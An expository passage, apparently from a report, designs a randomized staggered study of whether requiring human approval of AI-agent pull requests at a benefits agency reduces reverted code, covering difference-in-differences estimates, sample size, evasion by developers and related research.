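GitHub lets a project require an approval before anyone can merge a change. Suppose AI agents write the benefits agency's software, and its developers can currently merge the agents' code without asking anyone. The agency could study the effect of review by introducing the approval requirement in some repositories earlier than in others.

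1. Identify AI-written requests by the agent account that submitted them, and apply the new rule only to those.
2. Put the repositories into batches in random order. Turn on the rule for one batch at a time, so that a person other than the one who set the agent to work must approve each request.
3. Keep the automated tests and AI reviewers the same everywhere. The study then estimates what people add to those checks.
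4. Store the code as the agent first submitted it, the merged code, and all comments and test results.
5. For every AI-written request, record whether the team merged it and then reverted it within 90 days.
6. Compare the repositories that have the rule with those still waiting for it.

Suppose the first batch produces these results.

| Share of AI-written requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
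| Reviewed by a person, repositories with the new rule | 50% | 95% | +45 points |
| Reviewed by a person, repositories still waiting | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Merged and reverted, repositories with the new rule | 5.0% | 3.8% | −1.2 points |
| Merged and reverted, repositories still waiting | 5.0% | 4.7% | −0.3 points |

Difference-in-differences gives

effect of the rule = −1.2 − (−0.3) = −0.9 points.

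The rule added a human review to 45% of requests, so

effect of each added review = −0.9 ÷ 0.45 = −2 points.

The second estimate applies only to requests that nobody would have reviewed without the rule, which are probably less risky. It also assumes that the rule works only by adding reviews. But reviewers who have to approve many more requests may spend less time on the ones they would have reviewed anyway. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The 0.9-point fall includes any such effect, so it is the safer number to report.

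Reverts also have a version of the selective labels problem, because nobody can revert a change that the team never merged. A reviewer who rejected everything would bring the revert rate to zero. The agency should therefore report how many requests each group merged, and have graders judge the quality of a sample of the rejected ones.

The study has to be large. Detecting a fall from 5.0% to 4.1% in a simple comparison of two groups takes about 8,400 requests per group, according to the formula for random release. The agency would need more than that because requests in the same repository tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 requests per repository and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, it would need about three times as many (1 + 199 × 0.01), or roughly 125 repositories in each group.

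#### Assumptions and checks

A difference-in-differences estimate assumes that, without the rule, both groups' revert rates would have followed the same trend. Randomizing the order in which teams adopt the rule makes this assumption plausible. If teams chose their own dates, some would probably adopt the rule after a run of bad merges, and their revert rates might have fallen anyway.

The agency can plot the monthly rates before the rule to see whether the groups were already diverging. It can also test a fake start date, which should show no effect. He et al. tested an invented model release in August 2025 and found an "effect" as large as those of the real releases. They concluded that they couldn't separate the effects of new models from the company's general upward trend.

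The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. Using a basic regression, He and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised requests per developer by 42%. When they compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, the estimates fell to between 14% and 18% and were no longer clearly different from zero. They argue that these figures understate a benefit that grows with use.

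Developers may also avoid the rule by rushing to merge requests before it starts, submitting AI-written code under their own names, or combining several changes into one request so that they need fewer approvals. A sudden change in the number or size of AI-written requests would be a warning sign.

The agency should exempt reverts from the rule. A revert is often a pull request too, and if it has to wait for approval, fewer reverts will happen within 90 days and review will look more effective than it is. The agency should also wait until the 90 days have passed for the waiting repositories' pull requests before applying the rule there, since people who start reading new code closely may notice old mistakes and revert them.

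#### Rule changes that researchers have studied

A new review rule may produce approvals without producing more review. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) studied 222 repositories that adopted a CODEOWNERS file, which lists who is responsible for particular files and automatically asks them to review changes. In the 139 repositories that named individuals, the owners' share of human review work rose from 20% to 25% in the year after adoption. Total human review per request rose by only about 2%, so the file mostly moved work from other reviewers to the owners.

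Projects can require the owners' approval, but Lulla and colleagues didn't observe which ones did. They also didn't measure reverts or defects, and their data end in October 2024, before agents were submitting many pull requests. They compared each repository with its own past and collected no pull requests from repositories without the file, so they couldn't use difference-in-differences.

Projects' new AI policies could provide more rule changes to study. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and 74% of those 118 required human involvement. It also cites a 2026 study that linked adopting such policies to more disclosure of AI use and more discussion during review. These policies often introduce several requirements at once, so comparing outcomes before and after adoption isn't enough to isolate the effect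 of a required approval.

The agency could question some reviewers to find out whether they really check what they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. If a quarter of the changes were not adequately understood by anyone, auditing 17 changes chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such change. The proposal concerns people who direct AI research, but the agency could put similar questions to reviewers.

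### Comparing the submitted and merged code

The revert rates show whether the rule helped, and comparing the submitted code with the merged code can show how. As with letters, the number of edits is a poor guide to their importance. But with code, researchers can also run the version nobody used. If a developer fixes a bug two months after the merge and writes a test for it, a researcher can run that test on both versions. If both fail, the reviewer missed the bug. If only the merged code fails, something that happened during review introduced it.

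This method finds only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and some tests won't run on the older version. Researchers also need to know what prompted each edit. The agent may have changed its code because a person objected, an AI reviewer objected, or an automated test failed. Researchers can often tell which from dated comments and test results, but if a person and an AI reviewer pointed out the same mistake, they can't tell from the history whether the person's comment was necessary.

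The record is much less useful when people edit the AI's code before submitting it. A developer might ask for a function and correct a mistake in it before opening a pull request. The submitted version then already includes that person's review, so comparing it with the merged version measures only what later reviewers changed. The agency could recover the AI's own draft only by saving what the tool wrote in the developer's editor. The study of the approval rule can still work without that draft, but it estimates the effect of a second person's review.

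Developers save their work in steps called commits, and many teams squash all of a request's commits into one when they merge it. The main history then contains the final code but not the submitted code or the order of the edits. GitHub may still have the earlier commits on the request's page, but developers can also rewrite them before the merge. The agency should therefore copy the code when the agent first submits it and again after each round of comments.
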